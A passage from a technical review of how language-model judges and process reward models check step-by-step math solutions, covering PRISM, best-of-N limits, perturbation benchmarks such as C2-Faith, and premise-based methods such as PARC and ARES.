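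Longer reasoning improved the judges more than repeated attempts did. The step-level score of gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest, while a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts barely helped. In 2026 Barkallah and colleagues got more from repetition by rejecting a step if any of eight runs flagged it. This rule keeps errors found by only one run, which a majority vote would discard, but it also raises more false alarms. With GPT-5.4 mini, it caught around 90% of the wrong steps, with or without their method of rewriting proofs as blocks, though the rewritten proofs led to fewer false alarms. They report precision and recall, so their results can't be ranked against the 2025 scores.

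### Training a judge to reject more

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the tendency to accept wrong steps partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. If each step had an independent 73.1% chance of being correct, only about 15% of six-step solutions would be entirely correct. The labels also stop at the first error, so they omit any later errors that result from it.

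Ordinary training treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question, and a judge can do well on such data by favoring "yes". This can't fully explain the Qwen judge's behavior, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained it on automatically generated labels, not on PRM800K.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the judge on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same unfinished solution. If r_right and r_wrong are the judge's scores for the two steps, training minimizes:

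loss = −log σ(r_right − r_wrong), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss falls as the right step's score rises further above the wrong step's. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a judge can't reduce it by raising both equally.

PRM800K's labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more without new human labels, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong next steps at an earlier point, which brought the total to about 220,000. In the hall problem, the judge might see only "12 × 15 = 180" and have to choose between these two continuations:

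- 180 − 40 = 140 is the real next step.
- $1,120 − $500 = $620 is true, but the solution hasn't yet established either amount.

Preferring the first teaches the judge that a step's premises must come before it. But the method could just as easily use "6 × $50 + $200 = $500" as the wrong step, even though that calculation needs no earlier step and could reasonably come second. PRISM therefore teaches the judge to follow the original order, which only partly matches the dependencies between steps.

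The training started with easy pairs and moved on to closer ones. If the judge already scored the wrong step in a pair higher, the researchers dropped that pair as too hard to learn from reliably. Unfortunately, this also removed the judge's clearest mistakes from the training.

PRISM cut the Qwen judge's false-acceptance rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. In an average PRMBench solution, the judge would catch about 0.5 more wrong steps and reject about 1 more correct step. Plain accuracy would fall from about 85% to 82%. PRISM did more than make the judge stricter, because it offered a better trade-off between the two kinds of error over a range of thresholds.

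Both parts of the method seem to matter. The judge still passed 67.0% of the wrong steps when it had the extra data but ordinary training, and about 61% when it was trained on pairs without misplaced later steps.

Much of the improvement came in categories that test whether a step belongs where it is. After the last stage of training, the average PRMScore for redundancy and circular reasoning was 59.7, up from 52.1, while the average for false, contradictory and overconfident statements was unchanged at 71.0. This fits the training data, where many of the "wrong" steps are true but come too early.

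On ProcessBench, PRISM's average F1 fell from about 73 to about 72. The judge found the first error in more of the flawed MATH solutions (72.6%, up from 67.0%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (82.0%, down from 91.1%). The paper's column headings reverse these figures, which contradicts its text and is probably a mistake.

### How false acceptance limits selection

Agrawal and colleagues also worked out how false acceptance limits best-of-N selection. Suppose a model writes many independent solutions to a problem, and a fraction *p* of them are correct. A judge passes every correct solution and a fraction *a* of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random from those that pass.

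With p = 0.3 and a = 0.2, a thousand attempts would include 300 correct solutions, all of which pass. Of the 700 wrong ones, 140 pass. The chance of picking a correct solution is therefore 300 / 440, or about 0.68. In general, the limit is:

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

Generating more solutions makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it can't raise the success rate above this limit, because the extra attempts add correct and incorrect passing solutions in the same proportion. In this example, the success rate is 0.30 with one attempt, 0.47 with two, 0.61 with four and 0.68 with eight, and further attempts add almost nothing. Reaching 95% would require a false-acceptance rate of about 2.3%. The limit is lowest for hard problems. For example, if only 5% of attempts are correct, the success rate can't exceed 0.21 with a = 0.2.

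The paper argues that false alarms, by contrast, only slow the search down. It proves this for a judge with no false acceptances. When a judge makes both kinds of error, false alarms lower the limit too. If b is the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects, the limit becomes:

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

With b = 0.2, the earlier example falls from 0.68 to 0.63. The judge affects this figure through the ratio a / (1 − b), which is the rate at which it passes wrong work divided by the rate at which it passes correct work. On the PRMBench figures, PRISM lowers this ratio from 0.72 to 0.54, so its extra false alarms look worth accepting. This is only a rough guide, because the formula uses error rates for whole solutions and PRMBench measures them for steps.

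Most real judges also give graded scores, and the user picks the highest-scoring solution. The limit then depends on how many of the top-scoring solutions are correct. It could be higher than the formula gives if the judge's most confident verdicts are reliable, or lower if a few wrong solutions get especially high scores.

### What first-error scores leave out

Finding the first error sometimes requires following a dependency. If a writer correctly gets 180 seats in step 1 and then writes 170 − 40 = 130, the judge must compare the two steps to find the error. But the judge can find a first error such as 12 × 15 = 170 without looking at any earlier step. ProcessBench doesn't distinguish these cases, so we can't tell from its F1 how well a judge checks steps against their premises.

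The score also ignores everything the judge thinks about later steps. Imagine three judges reading version A of the hall problem:

- One rejects steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, which are the steps that the mistake affects.
- Another rejects all five steps, including the unrelated cost of hire.
- The last rejects step 1 and accepts everything built on it.

All three judges mark step 1 as the first error and get full credit. A fourth judge that rejects only the final $540 gets no credit, the same as a judge that finds no error.

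Organizing judges around the first error leaves out much of a solution's text. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps, and many of their first errors come between the second and sixth steps. Gan and colleagues also consider it a weakness that this approach ignores recovery. A writer who puts 170 by mistake and corrects it to 180 in the next line gets the same label as one who never notices the error.

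Some training methods, such as that of Gadetsky and colleagues, also teach the judge to predict only the position of the first error. A judge can therefore do well in both training and testing without learning which later steps an error affects.

Hard2Verify comes closer to testing this because it labels every step and counts a step as wrong if it is based on an error. Under its rule, the judge that rejects all five steps would be wrong about step 4, and the one that rejects only step 1 would be wrong about three steps. But the main scores combine all the steps in the benchmark, so they don't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The existing labels could be used to measure how often judges reject correct steps that come after the first error. Those steps can't be based on that error, so this rate would show how often judges extend an error to steps that don't depend on it. Measuring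 how often judges accept steps that do depend on an error would take new labels, because the benchmark doesn't separate later steps that are based on an earlier error from those that contain a new one.

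## Tests that change part of a solution and watch the judge

Researchers can also take a solution in which every step is correct, plant an error in one part, and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions. They already know where the error is, whereas ProcessBench and Hard2Verify need experts to find natural mistakes. The verdict on the original solution also shows whether the judge would have flagged an error anyway. However, a planted error may not look like one that a person or a model would make.

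### Replacing one step

For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step correct. In each solution, they chose a random step between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that a judge couldn't succeed by checking only the first or last line. A language model then rewrote that step to still sound plausible but no longer follow from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same.

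GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini each did two tasks. In the single-step task, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-solution task, the judge read all of it and named the first step that didn't follow, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also gave the judges the original versions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: rejects the altered step | Single step: rejects the original step | Whole solution: names the altered step | Whole solution: reports an error in the original |
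|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more of the altered steps than the other judges did, but it rejected nearly three in ten of the originals. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of error equal weight, was about 91% for o4-mini, 86% for GPT-4.1 and 83% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

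All three judges did much worse when shown the whole solution. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but they also raised so many false alarms that balanced accuracy was only 67% for GPT-4.1, 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 77% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Naming the altered step was even harder, although about three quarters of the answers that named a step were within one step of it.

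When the judges misidentified the altered step, they tended to pick an earlier one. The average answer was 0.8 steps before the altered step for GPT-4.1, 0.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.2 for o4-mini. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. The task encourages this because judges must name the first bad step. A judge that wrongly flagged step 3 and correctly flagged the planted error in step 7 would have to answer 3. But false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini raised the fewest on whole solutions and had the strongest tendency to answer too early.

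Some of the false alarms may come from the prompts. As printed in the paper, the prompts for both tasks leave out the problem statement, and the single-step prompt tells the judge to accept a step only if the earlier steps contain all the information needed to derive it. In the hall problem, step 4 uses the hire charges from the question and doesn't depend on any earlier step, so a judge that followed this instruction literally would reject a correct step. The same judge might raise fewer false alarms if it were given the question.

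A few of the planted errors are also debatable. One listed example changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is still true. The new line may be useless to the solution, but a judge could reasonably accept it. Most of the alterations seem clear, since all three judges caught 79.8% of them in the single-step task. o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the changes to a single number or operator but only 81% of moderate rewrites, although there were just 37 of those. The altered steps it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols on average, which suggests it checks calculations more reliably than claims in words.

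Mittal and Arike used one prompt for each task, so better wording might improve the results. In a later study, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), the judge identified the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and came within one step in 94. This is better than o4-mini's 68.0%, but the comparison is rough because the solutions were different.

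Training a model to reason at length also appears to help. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models an older test in which they must find the first mistake in solutions to five kinds of puzzle. OpenAI's o3 found 64.3% to 92.0% of the mistakes, depending on the puzzle, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. The paper's main experiments altered a model's own reasoning and checked whether it recovered, so they test the solver rather than a judge.

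### Deleting steps

Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges detect missing steps. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, a typical 13-step solution loses six steps. GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps, provided the reference scores.

With 10% of the middle steps removed, the judges' average scores were between 3.75 and 3.90, compared with a reference average of 3.47. With 70% removed, the reference average fell to 2.17, but the judges' averages were still 2.95 for GPT-4.1, 2.91 for o4-mini and 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1. A score of 3 is meant for solutions that contain most of the relevant steps. The judges were also poor at ranking solutions by how much reasoning they had lost. Even with 70% removed, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1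 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The reference scores are a weak standard for evaluating the judges. GPT-4.1 gave the same solutions an average of 2.17 as the reference and 2.95 as a judge. The main difference was that the reference saw a list of exactly what was missing, which may have made it harsher than a careful human would be. Some of the deleted steps are also easy to fill in. If the hall solution went straight from 140 seats for sale to an income of $1,120, a reader who knew the ticket price could supply the multiplication.

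Newer models also miss omissions more often than contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for errors in reasoning about images. Depending on the model, they detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions.

A judge that traced each step to its premises would notice many of these gaps. If steps 2 and 3 of the hall solution were missing, the $1,120 in step 5 would have no source. But a judge may also pass solutions with missing steps because it approves almost everything, so a high pass rate alone doesn't prove that it fails to trace premises. One small judge in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* answered "valid" on 148 of 150 items. To rule out this explanation, a deletion test also needs solutions with obvious errors that any working judge should reject.

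### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or altered parts of the text that a judge reads and measured how far its score moved. They tested four trained scoring models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters: two process reward models from Skywork, and one process and one outcome reward model based on Llama. They made six kinds of change:

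- removing the question
- removing the first half of the steps
- removing the second half of the steps
- removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer
- swapping the question for one from another problem
- putting random numbers in the question

With the smaller Skywork model as the judge, removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more, and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect of the four removals. Random numbers in the question changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on grade-school problems. Xu and colleagues concluded that these judges mainly check whether the text is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume.

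They then used the scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems. Skywork's judges chose among 16 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, and the Llama judges chose among 8 attempts by a much weaker model.

| What the judge saw | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
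| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| No second half of the steps | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| One attempt, no judge | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

(Two of the averages for Skywork 7B differ from the printed ones, which don't match the paper's own scores for the four sets.)

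These results don't establish that judges ignore the question, because a solution often repeats most of it. Someone who read only "12 rows × 15 seats = 180 seats" and "6 hours × $50 + $200 = $500" could reconstruct much of the hall problem and check every line. So a judge that checked the steps carefully would lose little without the question.

The results with swapped questions, however, suggest that the Llama judges do use the question. When given the wrong question, they chose slightly worse than a single attempt with no judge. A judge that ignored the question would have made the same choices as before. Random numbers in the question usually make a correct solution wrong, so a good judge should change its score a lot.

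The losses for Skywork's judges were small because selecting solutions with them had raised accuracy by only two or three points in the first place. The Llama outcome model had raised it by 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points. Removing half of the steps reduced it by about the same amount.

None of the six changes puts a wrong step into the solution, so the study can't show whether the judges check that each step follows from earlier ones. Removing the first half comes closest to testing this, because it leaves later steps without their premises. But every candidate lost its first half, so a judge could have lowered every score and still ranked the candidates in much the same order.

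A follow-up, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. Swapping questions typically lowered the larger Skywork judge's score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's score. Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning lowered Qwen's score by a full point for some solutions and left it about the same for many others. Skywork penalized the false assumptions less overall. Some of the unchanged scores may belong to solutions that were already flawed, since the solutions came from ProcessBench, which contains many flawed ones, and a score near 0 can't fall much further. Rewording a solution seldom changed either judge's score by more than 0.1.

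One judge reacted strongly to a mismatched question and the other to some false assumptions, so "Consistency, not causality" is too simple a description of both. All of these judges are also small by current standards.

### Cues that planted errors leave behind

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones for reasons unrelated to logic. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a judge reads the record of an agent's run and names the step or agent responsible for the failure. One benchmark includes 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game, each with one planted error among its 30 steps. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows it hadn't found the book.

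A simple classifier that looked only at the words in one step's reasoning at a time picked the planted error in all 311 runs, although finding that error should require comparing two steps. It also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole run, found 56% to 59% of the ALFAgent errors. A high score on these runs therefore doesn't show that a judge compared steps.

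The danger is greatest for judges trained on planted errors. In all but one of the ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning happened to stop at the planted step. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which did not have this training, lost at most 9 points, and rewording the faulty step made almost no difference to their scores. The judges in *C2-Faith* were not trained on its altered steps either, so such cues probably explain little of their success, although Mittal and Arike acknowledge that surface features may reveal some of the alterations.

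The ranking of judges can also depend on whether errors are planted or natural. In a benchmark that contains both, the word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in agent tasks were natural. Still, with a different mix of planted and natural errors, one judge would have scored higher than the other overall.

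### Following a change through the graph

Neither *C2-Faith* nor the study by Xu and colleagues shows whether a judge follows an error into the steps that depend on it. *C2-Faith* leaves every later step as it was, so the planted error doesn't spread. In the hall problem, this would be like changing step 2 to 180 + 40 = 220 while step 3 still multiplies 140 seats by $8. The test measures whether a judge notices that a step lacks local support, meaning the steps before it don't justify it. Xu and colleagues recorded only one score for each solution, so their results contain no verdicts on individual steps.

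A sharper test would change step 1 and look at its descendants, the steps reached by following one or more arrows from it. In the hall problem, these are steps 2, 3 and 5. The researchers could leave these steps unchanged, as *C2-Faith* does, or recompute them from the wrong figure, which gives version A.

| Step | Descendants left alone | Does it follow? | Descendants recomputed | Does it follow? | Is the result true? |
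|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 170 | No | 12 × 15 = 170 | No | No |
| 2 | 180 − 40 = 140 | No | 170 − 40 = 130 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 140 × $8 = $1,120 | Yes | 130 × $8 = $1,040 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | Yes | 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | $1,120 − $500 = $620 | Yes | $1,040 − $500 = $540 | Yes | No |

The right verdicts depend on what the judge's instructions ask for. If they ask whether each result is true, or tell the judge to reject any step that rests on an error, then recomputing should change the verdicts on steps 2, 3 and 5 but not on step 4. Two numbers would summarize the result:

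- D is the share of descendants whose verdict changes from "correct" to "wrong".
- U is the share of later steps with no connection to the error whose verdict changes in the same way.

A judge that follows the dependency graph has D = 1 and U = 0. One that rejects every step after an error has D = 1 and U = 1, and one that rejects only the altered step has D = 0 and U = 0.

If the instructions ask only whether each step follows from its premises, a good judge should accept all the recomputed descendants, but so would a judge that checked only the arithmetic on each line. In the version that leaves the descendants unchanged, step 2 uses 180 although step 1 gives 170. A good judge should reject that step, while a judge that checked only arithmetic would still accept it.

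| What the judge checks | 180 − 40 = 140 after "12 × 15 = 170" | 170 − 40 = 130 after "12 × 15 = 170" |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic on the line | Accepts | Accepts |
| Whether the result is true | Accepts | Rejects |
| Whether the step follows from its premises | Rejects | Accepts |
| Whether everything so far is correct | Rejects | Rejects |

The test would need some controls. Judges don't always give the same verdict twice, so the researchers should have the judge score the original solution more than once and count how many verdicts change even though the solution hasn't. They could also move step 4 to the beginning, which would keep the dependencies the same but put the cost of hire before the error. If a judge rejected step 4 only when it came after the error, its verdict would depend on the order of the steps and not on their dependencies.

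### How close the 2026 studies come

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) made small edits to 720 correct solutions and left the later steps unchanged. The solutions were to exam and competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Software made the edits, so they carried no traces of a language model's style. Three open models (DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and the older 8-billion-parameter R1-distill) then judged whether the reasoning was sound. The table shows how often each judge accepted the solution in a majority of its verdicts.

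| Edit | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle had no measurable effect on any of the judges, even though they were instructed to look for calculation errors. But the edit may often have been harmless. On four of the five sets of problems, half the solutions were longer than about 12,000 tokens, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used the changed number. In the long solutions that Lee and colleagues studied, most wrong steps had no connection to the final answer. If later work used the right digit, a reader might reasonably treat the wrong one as a typo.

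Wrong verdicts in the last two rows are harder to excuse. In the hall problem, changing only the final answer would leave a solution that works out $620 and then reports $540. Changing the figure wherever it appears, without recomputing the solution, would also turn the last calculation into the incorrect $1,120 − $500 = $540. A judge that checked the subtraction would reject both versions. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted the second kind more often, which suggests that they gave weight to agreement between the working and the answer. R1-distill accepted the first kind more often, but it accepted most wrong answers of either kind. These verdicts cover whole solutions, so they don't show which steps the judges would have rejected.

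R1-distill's results also show why repeated scoring matters. Its three verdicts on the same unedited solution disagreed 22% of the time, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) came closer to recomputing the later steps that depend on the changed one. It used linear equations because software can check every line. In one type of flawed solution, the later steps follow from a planted error and lead to a wrong answer. For example, a solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 might reach 2x = −10 instead of 2x = −12 and end at x = −5. The other type contains the same kind of error but ends with the right answer, x = −6, which doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge had to mark the answer as right or wrong, mark the whole solution as valid or invalid, and identify the first wrong step.

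With ordinary solutions, the judges found the first wrong step about equally often whether or not the later steps carried the error. GPT-OSS-20B identified it in 97.8% of the solutions that carried the error through and 98.1% of those that returned to the right answer. The figures were 97.2% and 98.3% for Phi-4-Reasoning, and 82.2% and 81.9% for Qwen3-14B. At least on short, familiar algebra, neither a consistent continuation nor a right answer hid the mistake from these judges.

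The three judges did far worse when the solution took an unusual but valid route, such as doubling both sides of the equation first. Each named the first wrong step in less than a quarter of the flawed solutions and rejected between 76% and 85% of the sound ones. GPT-OSS-20B rejected about 72% of the flawed solutions and 76% of the sound ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. Training Phi-4-Reasoning on examples that included the same kinds of unusual step raised its overall accuracy at locating errors in these solutions from 19.8% to 93.7%, but the improvement might not carry over to new kinds of step.

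The linear-equation solutions also have no equivalent of step 4, the most informative part of the hall example, because each line depends on the one before it. A judge that followed the arrows would therefore give the same verdicts as one that rejected everything after an error. Mazdarani and Toxtli also asked only for the first wrong step, not for a verdict on each later one.

Therefore, none of these 2026 studies measures both D and U. The most direct evidence about unconnected steps is still VISCO's finding that judges faulted unrelated sentences after a planted error. VISCO dates from 2024 and covers reasoning about images, so it is weak evidence of how current judges would treat step 4.

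Software could produce recomputed solutions on a larger scale. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a model's solution to a grade-school problem as a program, changes one quantity and runs it again. It does this to test the model that solved the problem, but the same method could carry a planted error through the steps that depend on it and leave the others unchanged. The results suggest that each recomputed solution would need checking, because when the original solution had the right answer, the program gave the correct new answer only 77.9% of the time.

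## Telling the judge which steps rely on which

A judge that reads a solution as plain text has to work out for itself which steps rely on which. Some methods make this easier by listing each step's premises before the judge gives a verdict, or by hiding text the judge shouldn't rely on. These methods range from a few extra prompts to formal languages in which a computer checks every inference.

### Premises first, verdicts second

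Mukherjee and colleagues call their method Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains, or PARC. It has three stages:

1. A language model reads the question and the solution up to a given step, then lists the earlier steps that this step uses.
2. The model checks the step twice. It looks for calculation errors in the step on its own, then asks whether the step is consistent with its premises, with the rest of the solution hidden.
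3. A program follows the arrows in the resulting graph. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program labels it an inherited error.

Ideally, each list meets the two conditions for a premise set: it is sufficient to check the step, and it contains nothing spare. PARC asks the model for such a list but doesn't test whether the list meets the conditions. With correct lists and correct checks, version A of the hall problem would come out like this:

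| Step of version A | Premises | Calculation alone | Against its premises | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 15 = 170 | None | Wrong | No earlier steps | Native error |
| 2. 170 − 40 = 130 | 1 | Right | Consistent | Inherited error |
| 3. 130 × $8 = $1,040 | 2 | Right | Consistent | Inherited error |
| 4. 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | None | Right | No earlier steps | Correct |
| 5. $1,040 − $500 = $540 | 3, 4 | Right | Consistent | Inherited error |

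The program works through the steps in order, so step 2 inherits the error from step 1, and step 3 inherits it from step 2. In version B, only the second check could catch the wrong subtraction in step 2, and the judge would also need to see the question.

### Missing and surplus premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on PERL, a dataset they built. They sampled right and wrong solutions from a small Llama model to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. They then had GPT-4o plant errors in right solutions and adjust the later steps to match, which gives recomputed solutions like version A. PERL has 607 solutions, with 764 native errors and 741 inherited ones.

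OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5. The graphs are also close to straight lines, with an average of 7.3 steps and an average longest path of 6.0. Few steps can therefore be unconnected to an earlier error, as the cost of hire is, so PERL is better for testing whether judges detect inherited errors than whether they avoid marking down unconnected steps.

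GPT-4o found 94% of the reference premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. Of the premises it listed, 86% on GSM8K and 69% on MATH were in the reference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model found 98% and 97% of the reference premises, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found only 64% and 60%.

The researchers also tried asking about every pair of steps separately. On correct GSM8K solutions, this raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 94% to 99%, but lowered the share of its listed premises that were right from 89% to 75%. Models often listed indirect dependencies. In the hall problem, this would mean giving step 1 as a premise of step 5.

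Mukherjee and colleagues care more about missing premises than surplus ones, because a judge can still check a step when given an extra premise, but not when a necessary one is missing. Suppose the model fails to list step 1 as a premise of step 2. The judge may then reject step 2, even though it is valid. If it accepts step 2 instead, nothing connects steps 2, 3 and 5 to the mistake, so all three pass.

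The longer the chain, the more likely the model is to miss a link between an error and the answer. Suppose only one path of six links connects them, and the model finds each premise with an independent probability of 0.9. The error's label then carries through all six links to the answer with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 0.97 per premise, the probability is about 83%.

In the third stage, surplus premises can also do harm. An extra arrow from step 1 to step 4 would make the program mislabel the cost of hire as an inherited error, but one from step 1 to step 5 would change nothing, because step 5 already inherits the mistake through steps 2 and 3. So the 69% precision on MATH matters less if most of the surplus premises are indirect dependencies.

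### What the judge gains

For comparison, the same models also labelled each step when given the whole solution up to that point. PARC was more accurate in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set. Mukherjee and colleagues put the improvement at 6 to 16 percentage points, but their full results range from a 5-point loss, for the smallest Llama model on MATH, to a 17-point gain. With PARC, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69% to 80% on GSM8K and from 67% to 76% on MATH.

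The results for wrong GSM8K solutions show which labels improved, measured by the share of each kind of step that the judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Reference premises | 96.8% | 60.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o | Premises it found itself | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
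| Llama 70B | Whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 70B | Reference premises | 90.2% | 75.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama 70B | Premises it found itself | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The very low scores for inherited errors may understate how many the judges detected. A judge that rejected the $540 but labelled it a calculation error got no credit. PARC leaves the "inherited" label to a program that always applies the definition, so some of PARC's advantage may come from consistent labelling.

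Even with PARC, GPT-4o missed more than half of the inherited errors. The program can pass on only the errors the judge found, and GPT-4o found only about 55% of the native ones. Better premise lists wouldn't help much. Across three models and four problem sets, replacing the premises the model found with the reference premises changed accuracy by −1.1 to +3.5 points.

PARC also raised more false alarms on harder problems. On entirely correct MATH solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 70B's fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. This may be because the calculation check shows the judge a step with no context, and a line of algebra may make little sense without the definitions before it.

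### Checking larger blocks

Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, argue that extracting minimal premises is too fragile for ordinary prose. Their method lets the user choose how much text to check at once and how much earlier text to show. The unit can be a single equation or a block, such as a paragraph. The context can be the unit's direct premises or everything the judge has accepted so far. Either way, the judge accepts a unit only if:

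- it has already accepted all the unit's premises, and
- the unit follows from them.

This rule would accept step 4 of version A and reject the others if it were applied to every step. But the procedure usually stops at the first failure, so it would reject step 1 and never reach the cost of hire.

The first test used an artificial task with known dependencies between steps. A program added each neighbouring pair in a row of four-digit numbers to make the next row, and repeated this until one number remained. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half the cases, the program changed one digit in one of the sums. The judge either read the whole calculation or checked one addition at a time, seeing only its two inputs. With eight starting numbers, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an F1 of 49.5 when it read the whole calculation and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately.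 This is strong evidence that splitting up a long check can help, but a judge that checks each sum separately has little need to follow dependencies.

For ProcessBench, Fang and colleagues used whole paragraphs as blocks and showed the judge all the earlier paragraphs it had accepted. The table gives F1 scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Judge | Problems | Whole solution at once | PARC | Paragraph by paragraph |
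|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| 7B | MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| 32B | GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| 32B | MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| 72B | GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| 72B | MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

This setting hardly uses a graph, because the judge reads the paragraphs in order and sees everything before each one. It still beat PARC in all six rows. The PARC scores come from its creators' public reply to reviewers, so differences in prompts could explain some of the gap.

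The choice of benchmark probably matters too. On ProcessBench, the judge only has to find the first error, and every step before it is sound. Hiding earlier steps can remove distractions, but there are no faulty premises to hide, and hiding a premise that the current step needs still does harm. PARC might have an advantage on a benchmark that scored the steps after the first error.

Some of the gains over whole-solution judging came with more false alarms. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 rose from 46.0 to 60.5, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 90.0% to 64.6%. Newer judges may also benefit less from splitting the task, as GPT-5.4 mini gained little when Barkallah and colleagues asked it about each step separately.

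### Dropping the steps that fail

You and colleagues use a different method, called ARES, which needs no premise lists. It removes doubtful steps from view, so that later steps can't rely on them. It starts with the given facts and a checker that estimates how likely a set of claims is to entail the next one. For each claim in order:

1. The checker reads the claims kept so far and gives the new claim a probability.
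2. The program keeps the claim with that probability and otherwise drops it.

The program repeats the whole process many times and scores each claim by its average probability over the runs. A doubtful claim therefore supports later claims in only some of the runs.

For version A, suppose the checker gives 12 × 15 = 170 a probability of 0.1. For any other step, it gives 0.95 if the premises are present and 0 if one is missing. Step 2 then scores 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.10. Step 3 scores 0.09 and step 5 scores 0.08, while step 4 scores 0.95 because it needs only the question. ARES separates the affected steps from the unaffected one without a graph. But it doesn't distinguish native errors from inherited ones, because both get low scores.

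The scores of sound steps can also fall along a chain, as a product of step scores does, unless the checker is nearly certain about each step.

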